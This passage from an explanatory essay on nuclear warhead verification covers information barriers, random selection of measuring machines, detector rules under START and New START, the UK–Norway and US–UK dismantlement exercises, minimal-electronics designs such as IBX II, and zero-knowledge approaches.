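The host similarly worries that an inspector with a chance to tamper with the machine might add a hidden memory or transmitter that stays inactive during every test and starts working only when a real warhead is in the chamber. Each side therefore wants to be the last to look inside the machine.

Suppose the inspector examines the machine in private on Monday, the host does so on Tuesday, and they measure the warhead on Wednesday. The host is satisfied, but the inspector knows that the host had a day to change something. If they reverse the order, the host has the same worry about the inspector. They could examine the machine together on Wednesday morning, but they would have little time, and some thorough methods, such as cutting open a chip, would destroy the machine they were about to use. In practice the host gets its way, and Kouzes and Fuller say that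 the inspector never has the last private access before a classified measurement.

After the measurement, the inspector and the host disagree again, this time over who keeps the machine. The inspector would like to take it home and dismantle it, since this is the most direct way to check the unit that gave the answer. The host wants to keep it because it has handled secret data. A machine that loses all its data when the power goes off should be safe to hand over, but the host would have to be sure that no trace remained that a foreign laboratory could find, given plenty of time.

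Under the usual American definitions, the host must have total confidence that nothing will leak, while the inspector needs only "appropriate" confidence in the result. MacArthur and colleagues argue that the two sides are more equal than this suggests, for two reasons. Most agreements are reciprocal, so a host that takes unfair advantage must expect the same treatment when it becomes the inspector. Either side can also veto the design. But an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons will never host such an inspection, so in that case the reciprocity argument fails and only the veto remains.

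How a machine is designed and built usually favours one side. In ordinary IAEA inspections of civil nuclear material, the inspectors design and build the instrument, and the host then gets a chance to check it. For the Los Alamos demonstration of 2000, the host designed, built and certified the machine, and the inspecting side got what MacArthur and colleagues call an often very constrained opportunity to authenticate it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* (2010) treats certification and authentication as one job. Its definition of "equipment authentication" requires both parties to approve the equipment as meeting an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information and able to perform only agreed tasks.

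### What the inspector can check

The inspector can start with the documents. If the host provides complete drawings, parts lists and program code, the inspector can follow the data from the detector to the light and look for steps that shouldn't be there. MacArthur and colleagues suggest that the documents should be detailed enough for an outsider to build a copy. Without them, the inspector would have to work out the design from the machine itself, which takes much more work. But the documents describe the machine the host says it built, so they would not show a hidden switch.

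The design affects how much there is to check. Both sides want to avoid "black boxes", parts that one of them does not fully understand, and they list nearly the same design principles: simplicity, modularity, openness and no unnecessary functions. Kouzes and Fuller would accept worse performance to meet these principles. They suggest an older processor might be better than a more powerful one with many features the measurement does not need, and they would prefer a minimal operating system or none. Archer's *Third Generation Attribute Measurement System* describes an American system of 2005–08 whose designers used as many commercial parts as possible, which made it easier to build but harder to authenticate.

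The inspector can also measure unclassified samples on a separate instrument, with full access to the data, and check whether the host's machine gives the same results. For items that nobody has available as samples, the two sides can use a pulse generator to feed the electronics recorded or artificial pulses in place of detector signals, but this does not test the detectors. Both methods are functional tests, so neither can rule out a hidden switch.

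Inspecting the software goes further. Kouzes and Fuller describe the inspector reading the source code, the version that programmers write, then using the original programmers' tools to translate it into the form that the machine runs, and comparing the result with the program installed in the machine. The comparison is necessary because the machine may be running something other than the code the inspector read. For widely sold commercial software, the inspector could instead compare the installed program with a copy bought anonymously, which the host could not have doctored specially. A doctored translation tool could still insert the same hidden instruction into both copies. The inspector must also trust the chip that holds the installed program to return its real contents.

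To check the hardware, inspectors can photograph the circuit boards and compare them with the drawings and with a duplicate machine in their own laboratory. On the duplicate, they can also trace signals and make measurements that they would not have time for during a short joint visit. A photograph shows whether a chip has the right label and is in the right place, but it does not show the circuits inside, and chips have become far more complex since Kouzes and Fuller wrote. Even by examining the duplicate thoroughly, inspectors learn little about the machine in the host's building unless they have reason to think the two are alike.

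Seals and cameras are supposed to preserve whatever confidence the inspector has gained. A seal on the cabinet shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera watching the seal makes cheating harder, because the host would have to defeat both at the same time. But a seal only preserves the machine's condition at the time of sealing, including any hidden switch already inside. Inspectors also have to leave the equipment for long periods in a building the host controls, and MacArthur and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to keep custody of it there. Repairs and upgrades break the seals, and the inspector may then have to authenticate the machine again.

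### Random selection and the Los Alamos procedure

Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool. The host supplies several identical machines, and the inspector decides which one to use and which to take away and examine. A host that alters a machine must do so without knowing whether the inspector will use it or take it away. MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos built this into a six-step procedure.

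1. Host and inspector design the machine together. They share as much of the building and testing as possible, and each receives an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector randomly selects one copy for the inspection and one or more to take home. The remaining copies go into storage under joint seal, as spares.
4. The inspector examines the copies in its own laboratory with any test it likes. The simplest is to see whether they match the documented design exactly.
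5. Host and inspector test the selected machine together in the host's facility.
6. They use the machine to measure the declared item.

This largely settles the dispute over last access. The host has examined every copy in private, so it can accept whichever one the inspector picks, and the inspector picks only after the host has finished. The copies that leave the country have never measured a warhead and contain no secrets. The machine used on a warhead stays with the host, so the inspector cannot open it and relies on having opened others like it.

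Random selection is worthless if the host can swap the selected machine for another, so the inspector must be sure that this did not happen. MacArthur and colleagues require the host to guard the machine between certification and inspection so that it stays certified. From the moment of selection, the inspector must also keep its own custody of the machine to be inspected and of the copies on their way to the laboratory.

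The paper gives no odds, but we can calculate them for a simple example. Suppose the host supplies ten machines. The inspector dismantles five at random, then uses one of the other five, also chosen at random. Assume for now that dismantling always reveals an alteration. If the host has altered one machine, that machine has a 1/2 chance of escaping dismantling and then a 1/5 chance of being picked, so the host has a 1/10 chance of succeeding.

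If the host alters more machines, the inspector is more likely to use an altered one, but much more likely to find one first. If the host has altered five, they all go undetected only if the inspector dismantles the five unaltered ones. There are 252 ways to choose five machines from ten, so the probability is 1/252. For *k* altered machines, the host's chance of success is C(10 − *k*, 5)/252 × *k*/5, where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from *n*.

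| Altered machines | Chance that the inspector dismantles at least one | Chance that the inspector dismantles none and uses an altered one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 0% |

The host does best by altering just one machine. Dismantling more machines would make detection more likely but would not reduce the host's 10 per cent chance of success, because each of the ten is equally likely to be the one used. The two sides can reduce that chance by building more machines. With 20, it falls to 5 per cent. They can also start with a new batch for each inspection, because if they keep using the same machine for years, the host needs to succeed only once. A host that altered one machine in each of three batches would succeed all three times with probability 1/1,000, and would escape detection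 all three times with probability 1/8.

This all assumes that dismantling a machine reveals the alteration. If it does not, the host can alter all ten machines without being caught. Dismantling more copies does not help, because examiners who overlook the flaw in one will probably overlook it in the rest. Such a flaw could be a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change hidden inside a chip during design or manufacture, or a weakness in the joint design that only one side has noticed. Random selection is a good defence against a host that alters some of the machines, but it does not help the laboratory recognise an altered one.

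The method also uses up equipment, and five of the ten machines in the example are taken apart. The host and inspector can save money by applying random selection to parts, such as the memory chips that hold the programs, before each use. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection carried to extremes can be cumbersome and expensive, and say that its operational practicalities "are not well understood". They also knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow on site. Their procedure assumes that both states are committed to the agreement. This is reasonable for getting two sets of engineers to cooperate on a design, but the inspector needs protection most when the host is not committed.

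There is little experience with authenticating a complete system. Archer describes an American project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for a machine that would measure uranium and explosives as well as plutonium. Earlier systems had gone through certification, but Archer admits that authentication "has not been truly exercised in the past". To remedy this, the project involved separate authentication and certification teams from the start, each with its own goals. This should keep the inspector's needs from becoming an afterthought. But all the participants Archer lists are American laboratories and plants, so the authentication team would be playing the part of a foreign inspector.

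Checking can never bring certainty, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. Kouzes and Fuller describe a scale of authentication from 0 to 4, adapted from an international standard for computer security. At level 0, the inspector has no basis for confidence, for instance because the developer has provided no documents and let nobody watch a full test. Kouzes and Fuller regard level 1 as the minimum for monitoring equipment but prefer level 3, which requires a system highly resistant to exploitation. Level 4 is the most that is economically possible. Mayhew and colleagues consider the choice of a sufficient level political and expect it to change as arsenals shrink. They think cheating over 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than cheating over 10 per cent of 100. By that reasoning, a 1 in 10 chance of fooling the machine might be tolerable early in disarmament and unacceptable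 near the end.

### Detectors under the missile treaties

Inspectors have used radiation detectors under real treaties whose rules included simpler versions of several of these remedies. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspection protocol allowed the parties to measure radiation from the nuclear parts of weapons. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia paper, this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with those parts.

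START, signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out the detailed rules for neutron detectors that the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission later added. The inspecting state supplied the detectors. Before first using them, it had to give the host one of each item, except the radioactive calibration source, to buy or examine, and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse them. When the detector sets arrived at the point of entry, the host could partly dismantle them in the inspectors' presence, as long as it did no damage. The inspectors could then check that the detectors still worked, and the sets went into the inspecting state's tamper-proof containers in a secure room.

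For each inspection, the inspectors examined the containers and chose one of up to three stored sets, or used an extra set they had brought. They had up to four hours to test it. At the site, the host's escort took the readings while the inspectors watched. One use was to show that a cruise missile or its container gave off no more neutrons than its surroundings. The escort first measured the background twice. The limit was the average of the two measurements plus four times the square root of that average, so an average of 100 counts gave a limit of 140. The inspectors chose up to four points for the escort to measure, and if no reading exceeded the limit, the object needed no further inspection.

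A low reading could also mean that the container was blocking neutrons, and START had a test for this. The escort placed the calibration source inside the container and measured the neutrons that came through the wall, then measured the same source from the same distance without the container. The inspectors could compare the two readings to see how much the wall absorbed.

New START, signed in 2010, added the option of using the host's own detectors. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* allowed this if the treaty's bilateral commission agreed. The host then had to give the inspecting state one of each model to buy or examine, with documents explaining its physical principles and design, and wait up to 30 days for an answer. Inspectors could partly dismantle the detectors at the point of entry, seal them and choose among them at each inspection. Without the commission's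 agreement, the inspecting state supplied the detectors, much as under START. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors first used a new Sandia model in Russia shortly before February 2018.

The New START rules for host-supplied detectors resemble the Los Alamos procedure but protect less well against a hidden switch. The host picked the example that the inspecting state took home, so it could hand over one that had not been tampered with. At most three sets were in storage, and inspectors could examine them only nondestructively.

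The treaty could accept this because its measurements were much less sensitive. The host used the detector to show that an object it had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear, so there was no warhead design to hide. Inspectors watched the measurement, recorded the counts and could do the arithmetic themselves. If no detector worked at the site, they noted this in their report and continued the inspection, since the treaty also gave them data exchanges and visual checks. An inspection meant to confirm a warhead by its radiation could not continue without a working detector, because the light on the machine would be its main result.

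## What the UK–Norway Initiative built and learned

The Los Alamos procedure starts with the host and the inspector designing the instrument together. Britain and Norway began trying this in 2007, five years before the procedure was published. Both parties agree on what the instrument measures, how it processes the data and which components it contains, and each can study the whole plan before anyone builds anything. The inspector should then have less to work out than if the host supplied a finished instrument. The method also suited these two partners because Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not justify any design choice to it by citing warhead data.

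Britain's defence ministry and AWE worked with four Norwegian research institutes, including the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, was an independent observer. The British and Norwegian teams worked on an information barrier and on managed access, meaning the rules and preparations that let inspectors into a sensitive site without exposing its secrets.

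### The detector

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the first version of the barrier. AWE built one prototype, and the two Norwegian institutes named above built another from the same design. Each consisted of a germanium detector and a light, battery-powered box of standard commercial electronics. The box checked whether the gamma rays matched the declared material, lit a green or red lamp, and immediately deleted the data.

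The electronics were modular so that inspectors could look for unauthorised changes. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for another and then check the modules thoroughly. After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the data processor. This limits the dispute over who keeps the machine to the data processor. However, the processor sets the colour of the lamp, so it is also the most likely place for a hidden switch.

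The first prototypes were designed to detect cobalt-60, which let the Norwegians test the whole system without using weapons plutonium. Cobalt-60 is easy to detect because its two main gamma-ray peaks are strong and far apart, whereas the peaks that distinguish plutonium isotopes are weak and close together.

By 2015 the device could test plutonium in the laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that it confirmed that plutonium was present and that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. The Los Alamos isotope test used the inverse ratio, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 is the same as a ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 above 10. The device had no mass test, although the partners had proposed one in 2010. They had also noticed that inspectors can only confirm what the host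 declares. If the host declares no mass, the device has nothing to compare its measurement with. Without a mass test, a small piece of weapons-grade plutonium could pass as easily as a warhead's core, provided enough of its gamma rays reached the detector.

The main trial took place in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors present from Euratom, the European body that checks civil nuclear material. The plutonium samples weighed hundreds of grams each and had a range of isotopic ratios. The team then changed the device to make its results more accurate, and in 2014 tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised standard samples, which also had a useful range of ratios. The team used the results to evaluate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory, but the 2015 paper gives no figures. The published results are therefore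 evidence that the device can measure the ratio in real plutonium, but they don't establish how often it gives the wrong result.

Even a published rate would depend on which samples the team had chosen. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 10 and the measured ratio has a normally distributed error of 10 per cent.

| True ratio | Correct answer | Chance of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
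| 15 | Pass | About 1 in 2,300 |
| 11 | Pass | 18% |
| 9 | Fail | 13% |
| 4 | Fail | Practically zero |

The same machine would seem almost perfect if a laboratory tested only samples with ratios of 15 and 4, but poor if it tested samples with ratios of 11 and 9. The laboratory team knows the true ratio of each sample, but an inspector in a weapons plant does not. Norway and the United Kingdom described interpreting results from such unknown items as the remaining challenge.

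The partners also wrote two versions of the software that performed the same calculation, to see which would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, a programming language that people can read fairly easily, but the inspector has to trust the compiler, the program that translates Ada into instructions for the processor. The other was in assembly code, which corresponds closely to those instructions. An inspector can compare assembly code more directly with the contents of the memory chip, but the program is harder to follow.

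The Initiative published the method of calculation in detail, and Norwegian scientists later looked for faults in it. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, reanalysed plutonium spectra from the device's development. To calculate the ratio, the program fits curves to the peaks in the spectrum, so a poor fit gives a wrong ratio. Preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in the fitting. The researchers also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined how someone could use other radioactive sources to spoil the result. These criticisms are serious because the device is meant for a building full of other nuclear material, where the host controls what stands nearby.

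Two years later, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) tried the same calculation on spectra from used reactor fuel. The results agreed well with those of PC-FRAM, an established program for calculating isotopic composition, though other radioactive nuclei caused some discrepancies. This is encouraging because used fuel contains many radioactive substances besides plutonium, which make its spectrum much messier than that of clean plutonium. The error rates are still missing, however, because agreement between two programs analysing the same data is little evidence of how often a finished device would light the wrong lamp.

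### Torland and Luvania

The Initiative's exercises used two fictional countries, Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which did not. Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one of them. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, so each had to see the problem from the other's position. The swap also reduced the risk that a British player would reveal something about real weapons. Using a group of Norwegian buildings as the weapons complex reduced that risk too. A cobalt-60 source represented the bomb's plutonium core.

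The Luvanian inspectors visited the site in December 2008 to see it and negotiate what they could do there. They returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement, which took several days. Torland's staff checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. The staff also covered sensitive objects, marked off forbidden areas, issued numbered notepads, and read the notes before releasing them. Torland supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

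The inspectors' main job was to maintain the chain of custody, the continuous evidence that nobody had swapped or altered the bomb or its core. First they swept the room for hidden material with gamma-ray and neutron detectors. Then they put seals on the inside of the room and on the containers. Torland supplied the seals, so the inspectors added their own glitter, set at random in glue, so that nobody could swap a seal unnoticed. They photographed the glitter and later flicked between old and new pictures to make any change stand out. The information barrier checked the container with the declared weapon at the start and the container with the core after each stage. Ordinary detectors checked that all the other containers held no radioactive material.

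The barrier gave a green light all four times it was used. The inspectors reported high confidence that the objects declared as the Odin bomb had gone through the declared process, and Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. But Norway and the United Kingdom also listed many weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Covered tools could have hidden a container for smuggling material out. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The players only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment.

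The paper mentions several points at which Torland could have diverted material or deceived a detector. It asks whether a host would risk exploiting unforeseeable opportunities that were unlikely to recur. That is a fair question if the host has to rely on luck, but a host that owns the building can prepare opportunities in advance. The paper itself notes, in discussing the seals, that the host has all the resources of a state.

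A more basic gap is what the Initiative called the initialisation problem, which is how to confirm that the item inspectors first receive is the declared warhead. None of the measures used in 2009 solved it. Torland provided redacted documents with serial numbers and dates, and let a few inspectors see the bomb's outer casing, but a state could forge both. If the item were a fake, a perfect chain of custody would show only that it was the same item from start to finish.

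By the end, the two teams had become friendly. The partners later distinguished trust, an expectation about the other side's motives, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Their 2015 paper warned that familiarity could lead a party to mistake trust for confidence. This may have happened to some extent in 2009, since both teams reported high confidence despite what the paper calls obvious weaknesses. From 2013 the Initiative and King's College London ran six exercises with students from countries including Russia, Egypt and the United States to study how inspectors form these judgements.

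### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries exchanged roles, with Britain playing Torland and Norway playing Luvania, and met at an AWE site in Britain. To find out how strict security would affect an inspection, the planners told the British team to put security first and to react to requests without volunteering help. They accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied.

The task was only a first visit to the building where inspectors would receive the bombs. The Luvanians were to learn how the building fitted into the dismantlement process, try out seals on a container, and plan later monitoring, including where to put the radiation detector with its information barrier. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* reports that they got little of what they asked for. On the first day they requested building plans, satellite-positioning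 readings, transport details, a view of all ten bombs, background radiation measurements, and the container's dimensions and construction. Torland refused the plans and positioning readings, and would say nothing about transport timetables. It would not discuss how the container was made because it considered the container part of the bomb's physical protection. It also worried that even a background radiation reading might reveal what went on in the building.

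On the second day, explosives and radiation safety rules limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The inspectors assumed that the 75 minutes applied only to the room with the container, but Torland counted all time in the building, and changing into protective clothing used up much of it. Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways and could not explore the building or look into adjoining areas.

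The Luvanians left without a strategy for the gamma-ray measurement. A container's walls absorb some of the rays, so an inspector who doesn't know how the walls are built can't tell whether the detector would see a genuine core properly. A thick layer of metal might make a genuine item show a red light. Worse, a small plutonium source hidden in the container's wall might produce a green light when there was no core inside. A source behind the wall of the building might do the same, or add enough background radiation to confuse the analysis. The Luvanians could not rule out such deceptions, and had too little information to choose a detector position, a distance or a background check that would prevent them. The information barrier also kept them from inspecting the spectrum for anything odd.

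Choosing the seals went better. Torland offered a selection, and the inspectors randomly picked one set to take home and test destructively and another to put on the container. But both sides lost sight of the second set at some points on the way to the building, so the chain of custody failed within a day.

The UK-Norway Initiative compared inspectors' low confidence in the 2010 exercise with their high confidence in the 2009 exercise and concluded that a cooperative host could make inspectors more confident. The comparison is suggestive, but the exercises also differed in their teams, site and purpose. A cooperative host can also be dishonest. The 2010 host was secretive but had not been told to cheat, so the exercise measured how secrecy affects inspectors, not how well they detect cheating.

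Norway and the United Kingdom learned that a host can prepare general managed-access plans before a treaty but can complete the details only with its treaty partner. Inspectors will probably need several visits, with long discussions before the first. The host may have to change how its plant normally works, which can require approval from its own regulators and take a long time. The two countries also advised governments to ask why each fact is secret. A warhead's design must stay secret, but a state could reveal part of how it guards a building and then change its security to compensate. If Torland had been willing to do the same with its container, Luvania could have started planning a measurement.

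### The American–British exercise

Britain and the United States had been running their own exercises since 2002. A 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so they could work in operating plants and with real weapon materials. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* shows that even these close allies approached managed access differently. In 2002 at Burghfield, the British warhead assembly plant, briefed staff answered visitors' questions in their own words. This risked a slip but built confidence, and no secrets came out. At Pantex in 2006, the Americans used scripted answers to prevent slips, and the visitors at first wondered whether the people they were talking to really worked there. The Pantex visit also gave the British access that would not have been possible at an unclassified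 level, so Norway, or any other state without nuclear weapons, should expect less.

The largest U.S.-U.K. exercise ran from 2010 to 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes two invented countries, Tachonia, played by the United States, and Avalonia, played by Britain. They spent 18 months negotiating an agreement, the measuring and sealing equipment, and the procedures for using it. In November 2011, Tachonian monitors watched Avalonia dismantle a realistic mock-up of a nuclear device at Burghfield. The mock-up contained real fissile material and a harmless substitute for the explosives. The teams set up a controlled boundary of cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors around the work area to show that nobody had removed or swapped the material.

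These teams carried out equipment authentication, which the players in Norway in 2009 had not done, and they came into conflict over it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell on the reasons. The monitors did not expect to have to explain why they wanted a particular check or recommended accepting or rejecting a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could lead to a false finding that they had not complied. When the hosts tried to take part, the monitors found them intrusive and controlling and turned them away, which led the hosts to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

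Both positions are reasonable. An inspector who explains every check reveals which parts will get less attention, and the host could use this to hide an alteration. But a host that has no part in the checks cannot tell an honest rejection from a pretext, or a fault in the machine from damage done by the inspectors. These teams had chosen the equipment together and still disagreed about who could examine it and on what terms, so joint design alone does not settle this. A treaty would have to state which checks the inspector may do in private, when the inspector must give reasons, and what happens if one side rejects a machine.

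The exercise also showed how much a measurement can depend on assumptions about the object. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, this dependence is crucial for TRADS, the Sandia system that estimates a minimum mass of plutonium. The two countries measured the mock-up again in 2013, and in 2014 with its fissile material arranged in different shapes, to learn how sensitive the instruments were to such changes. They could do this because both were allowed to know what was inside. A Luvanian inspector would not have that knowledge and would have to rely on the host for such assumptions.

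### How far joint design has been tested

The Initiative's best result is that a state without nuclear weapons helped to choose every part of a warhead-verification instrument and, by the partners' account, received no weapon information in the process. The Russians at the Los Alamos demonstration watched a machine of American design, whereas the Norwegians had their own copy of the Initiative's instrument. Because the method was public, the Norwegians could return to it years later and criticise its treatment of background radiation. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that future partners start with a detailed joint specification of the data, analysis, hardware and software that takes account of how the host's safety and security rules will limit the machine's use.

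The inspector must still authenticate the particular machine in the host's building and protect it from tampering afterwards. The partners call both processes elaborate and time-consuming, and describe their device as a research tool that would be challenging to use operationally. Joint designers can also overlook the same flaw. Britain and Norway have good reason to tell each other about any flaw they find, whereas a rival host that noticed the weakness in the handling of background radiation would have had a reason to conceal it.

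No treaty inspection has used the device on a real warhead. British and American scientists have measured real warheads together since April 2001 and have tried barriers such as TRIS and TRADS in joint campaigns. But the two countries are allies whose 1958 agreement lets them share the secrets involved, so a failed barrier would not have leaked information outside that agreement. These campaigns are therefore good tests of the measurements but weaker tests of whether a host would trust the barrier with real secrets.

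Nobody has tested joint design between hostile states either. In December 2011 the Initiative invited twelve states without nuclear weapons to London to discuss its work, and the United States also attended. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop* records that the delegates thought the scenario realistic but noted that a real inspection might be more hostile. They widely accepted that systems both sides could trust still needed major technological development. *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, by Padilla, Siefert and colleagues at Sandia, still identifies the crux of the problem as building a barrier that an inspector can authenticate. A later exercise, NuDiVe, sponsored by France and Germany, staged dismantlement in a working radiation laboratory at Jülich in Germany. Irmgard Niemeyer, whose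 division at Jülich hosted the exercise, said the laboratory made it realistic, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. But the nuclear material participants removed was again simulated.

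## Measurements that need less trusted electronics

To trust an information barrier, an inspector has to know what every chip and every line of code in it does. Some researchers have tried to make this easier by building barriers from fewer, simpler parts. Others have designed measurements that never record the secret information, so inspectors can look at all the data and the host doesn't need a barrier.

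### Fewer parts to check

In *Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, Karpius and Williams of Los Alamos proposed rules for a machine that would be easier to authenticate. They wanted to avoid the problems of the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, an American machine built with commercial parts. Those parts had functions the measurement did not need, but inspectors would still have had to check them.

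Karpius and Williams compare machines by the number of states they can be in. A simple circuit may have only a few, so an inspector who takes a copy home can test them all. A desktop computer has effectively trillions, and one program running on it can alter another, so no series of tests can cover everything. Karpius and Williams also prefer hardware to software, because many companies dissect chips to reconstruct the circuits, often to settle patent disputes or study a competitor's product, but hardly anyone reconstructs a program by hand from its machine code.

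Any software that remains should be short and written in assembly code, so that the inspector does not have to trust a compiler. Karpius and Williams cite a 1984 account by the computer scientist Ken Thompson of a compiler he had written, which inserted a secret password into the Unix login program. A new compiler built with it would also insert the password, even if the new compiler's source code looked clean.

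Karpius and Williams designed a machine whose electronics would fit on one circuit board. Basic logic chips, with no software, count the neutrons and work out how many arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. A 32-bit processor that can handle fractions then calculates the mass of plutonium-240 from these counts. This processor is much harder to check than the logic chips. They hoped to avoid needing it by working out in advance which counts would correspond to an acceptable mass, but the equations were no simpler in reverse.

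The gamma-ray part of the design covers only the region from about 630 to 670 keV and has no adjustable settings. It adds up the counts in fixed windows and subtracts the background, whereas the UK–Norway device fits curves to the peaks. Karpius and Williams tested the program on four plutonium spectra, which covered two kinds of plutonium and both good and poor data. Its isotopic ratios were comparable with those from the established program FRAM. This suggests that a program short enough to read need not be much less accurate, though four spectra are a small sample.

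### A processor from the 1970s

A Princeton University team built the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) in 2015. According to Kütt and Glaser's *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), it followed the same general concepts as TRIS, the Sandia system that compares an item's gamma rays with a template. Apart from the detector, it needed only a high-voltage supply and a Red Pitaya, a small commercial board that digitises and analyses the detector's pulses. This made the IBX cheap and easy to copy, and anyone could read most of its software. But the processor and the board's circuit were proprietary, and the analysis ran on Linux, a very large operating system. An inspector could check the code the Princeton team had written but would still have to trust much of the hardware and operating system it ran on.

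For the next version, IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. They compared its processor, the MOS 6502, with those in earlier barriers.

| Device | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos machine of 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| Next-generation TRIS | AMD 586 | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
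| UK–Norway device | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

The 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502's circuits, drawn its complete circuit diagram and built a working copy from separate transistors. Its 8-micrometre technology makes its features large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. An inspector could therefore compare a chip with the known design, and a host would find it hard to hide an extra circuit.

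The chip's age is also reassuring. Its makers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they are very unlikely to have built in a switch that would work in a barrier designed 40 years later. This argument depends on the chip being that old, but the 6502 is still in production, and a host could put a new chip in an old case. Kütt and Glaser plan to examine chips with X-ray microscopes and suggest that proof of a component's age could be evidence that it is trustworthy.

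However, the team had to add two new cards to the computer, one to supply high voltage and one to digitise the pulses. Both contain commercial components to which the argument from age does not obviously apply. Kütt and Glaser say they could easily replace the high-voltage module with simple parts. The digitising chip is a greater concern because every measurement passes through it.

IBX II uses a sodium iodide detector and sorts gamma rays into 256 energy channels. It stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes a little over two minutes at the expected rate of 2,000 a second. Like TRIS, the program then compares broad bins with a template, but it uses 12 bins and a simpler formula. If *M* is the measured count in a bin and *T* is the template's count, it calculates

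χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

Random variation alone would add about 1 per bin to the total. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 more for its data, so one person could plausibly read all of it.

In a test with sodium-22 and caesium-137 sources, IBX II produced essentially the same spectrum as a modern commercial system. The team then used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item, and the same source with a weak caesium-137 source nearby as the fake. They measured each 150 times. The χ² values of the two were clearly separate, and the team arbitrarily chose 100 as the threshold. These tests show that a 6502 is powerful enough to record and compare spectra, but they are weaker evidence about real inspections, because the template came from the same cobalt-60 source that served as the genuine item. Real warheads of one type differ slightly, which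 is why TRIS needs tolerances.

Changing who supplies the electronics can also make them easier to trust. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) suggest that the inspector could supply an information barrier that outputs only a yes or no. The host uses it in the inspector's presence, inside a box that blocks radio signals, and commits to the answer without revealing it. The host then keeps the machine, can take it apart, and releases the answer only once satisfied that the machine did only what it was supposed to do. The host has unlimited time to look for a leak, and the inspector knows how the machine was built. But a host that saw a "no" could claim to have found something suspicious and refuse to release the answer, so the two sides would need a rule for that case.

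### Adding up to a known number

Simpler electronics still handle secret data. To avoid this, Princeton researchers adapted zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s. These proofs let one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If the buckets started with 8,314 marbles each and now hold 8,514 each, the bags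 were equal. Bob never saw the starting number, so he cannot work out that each bag held 200.

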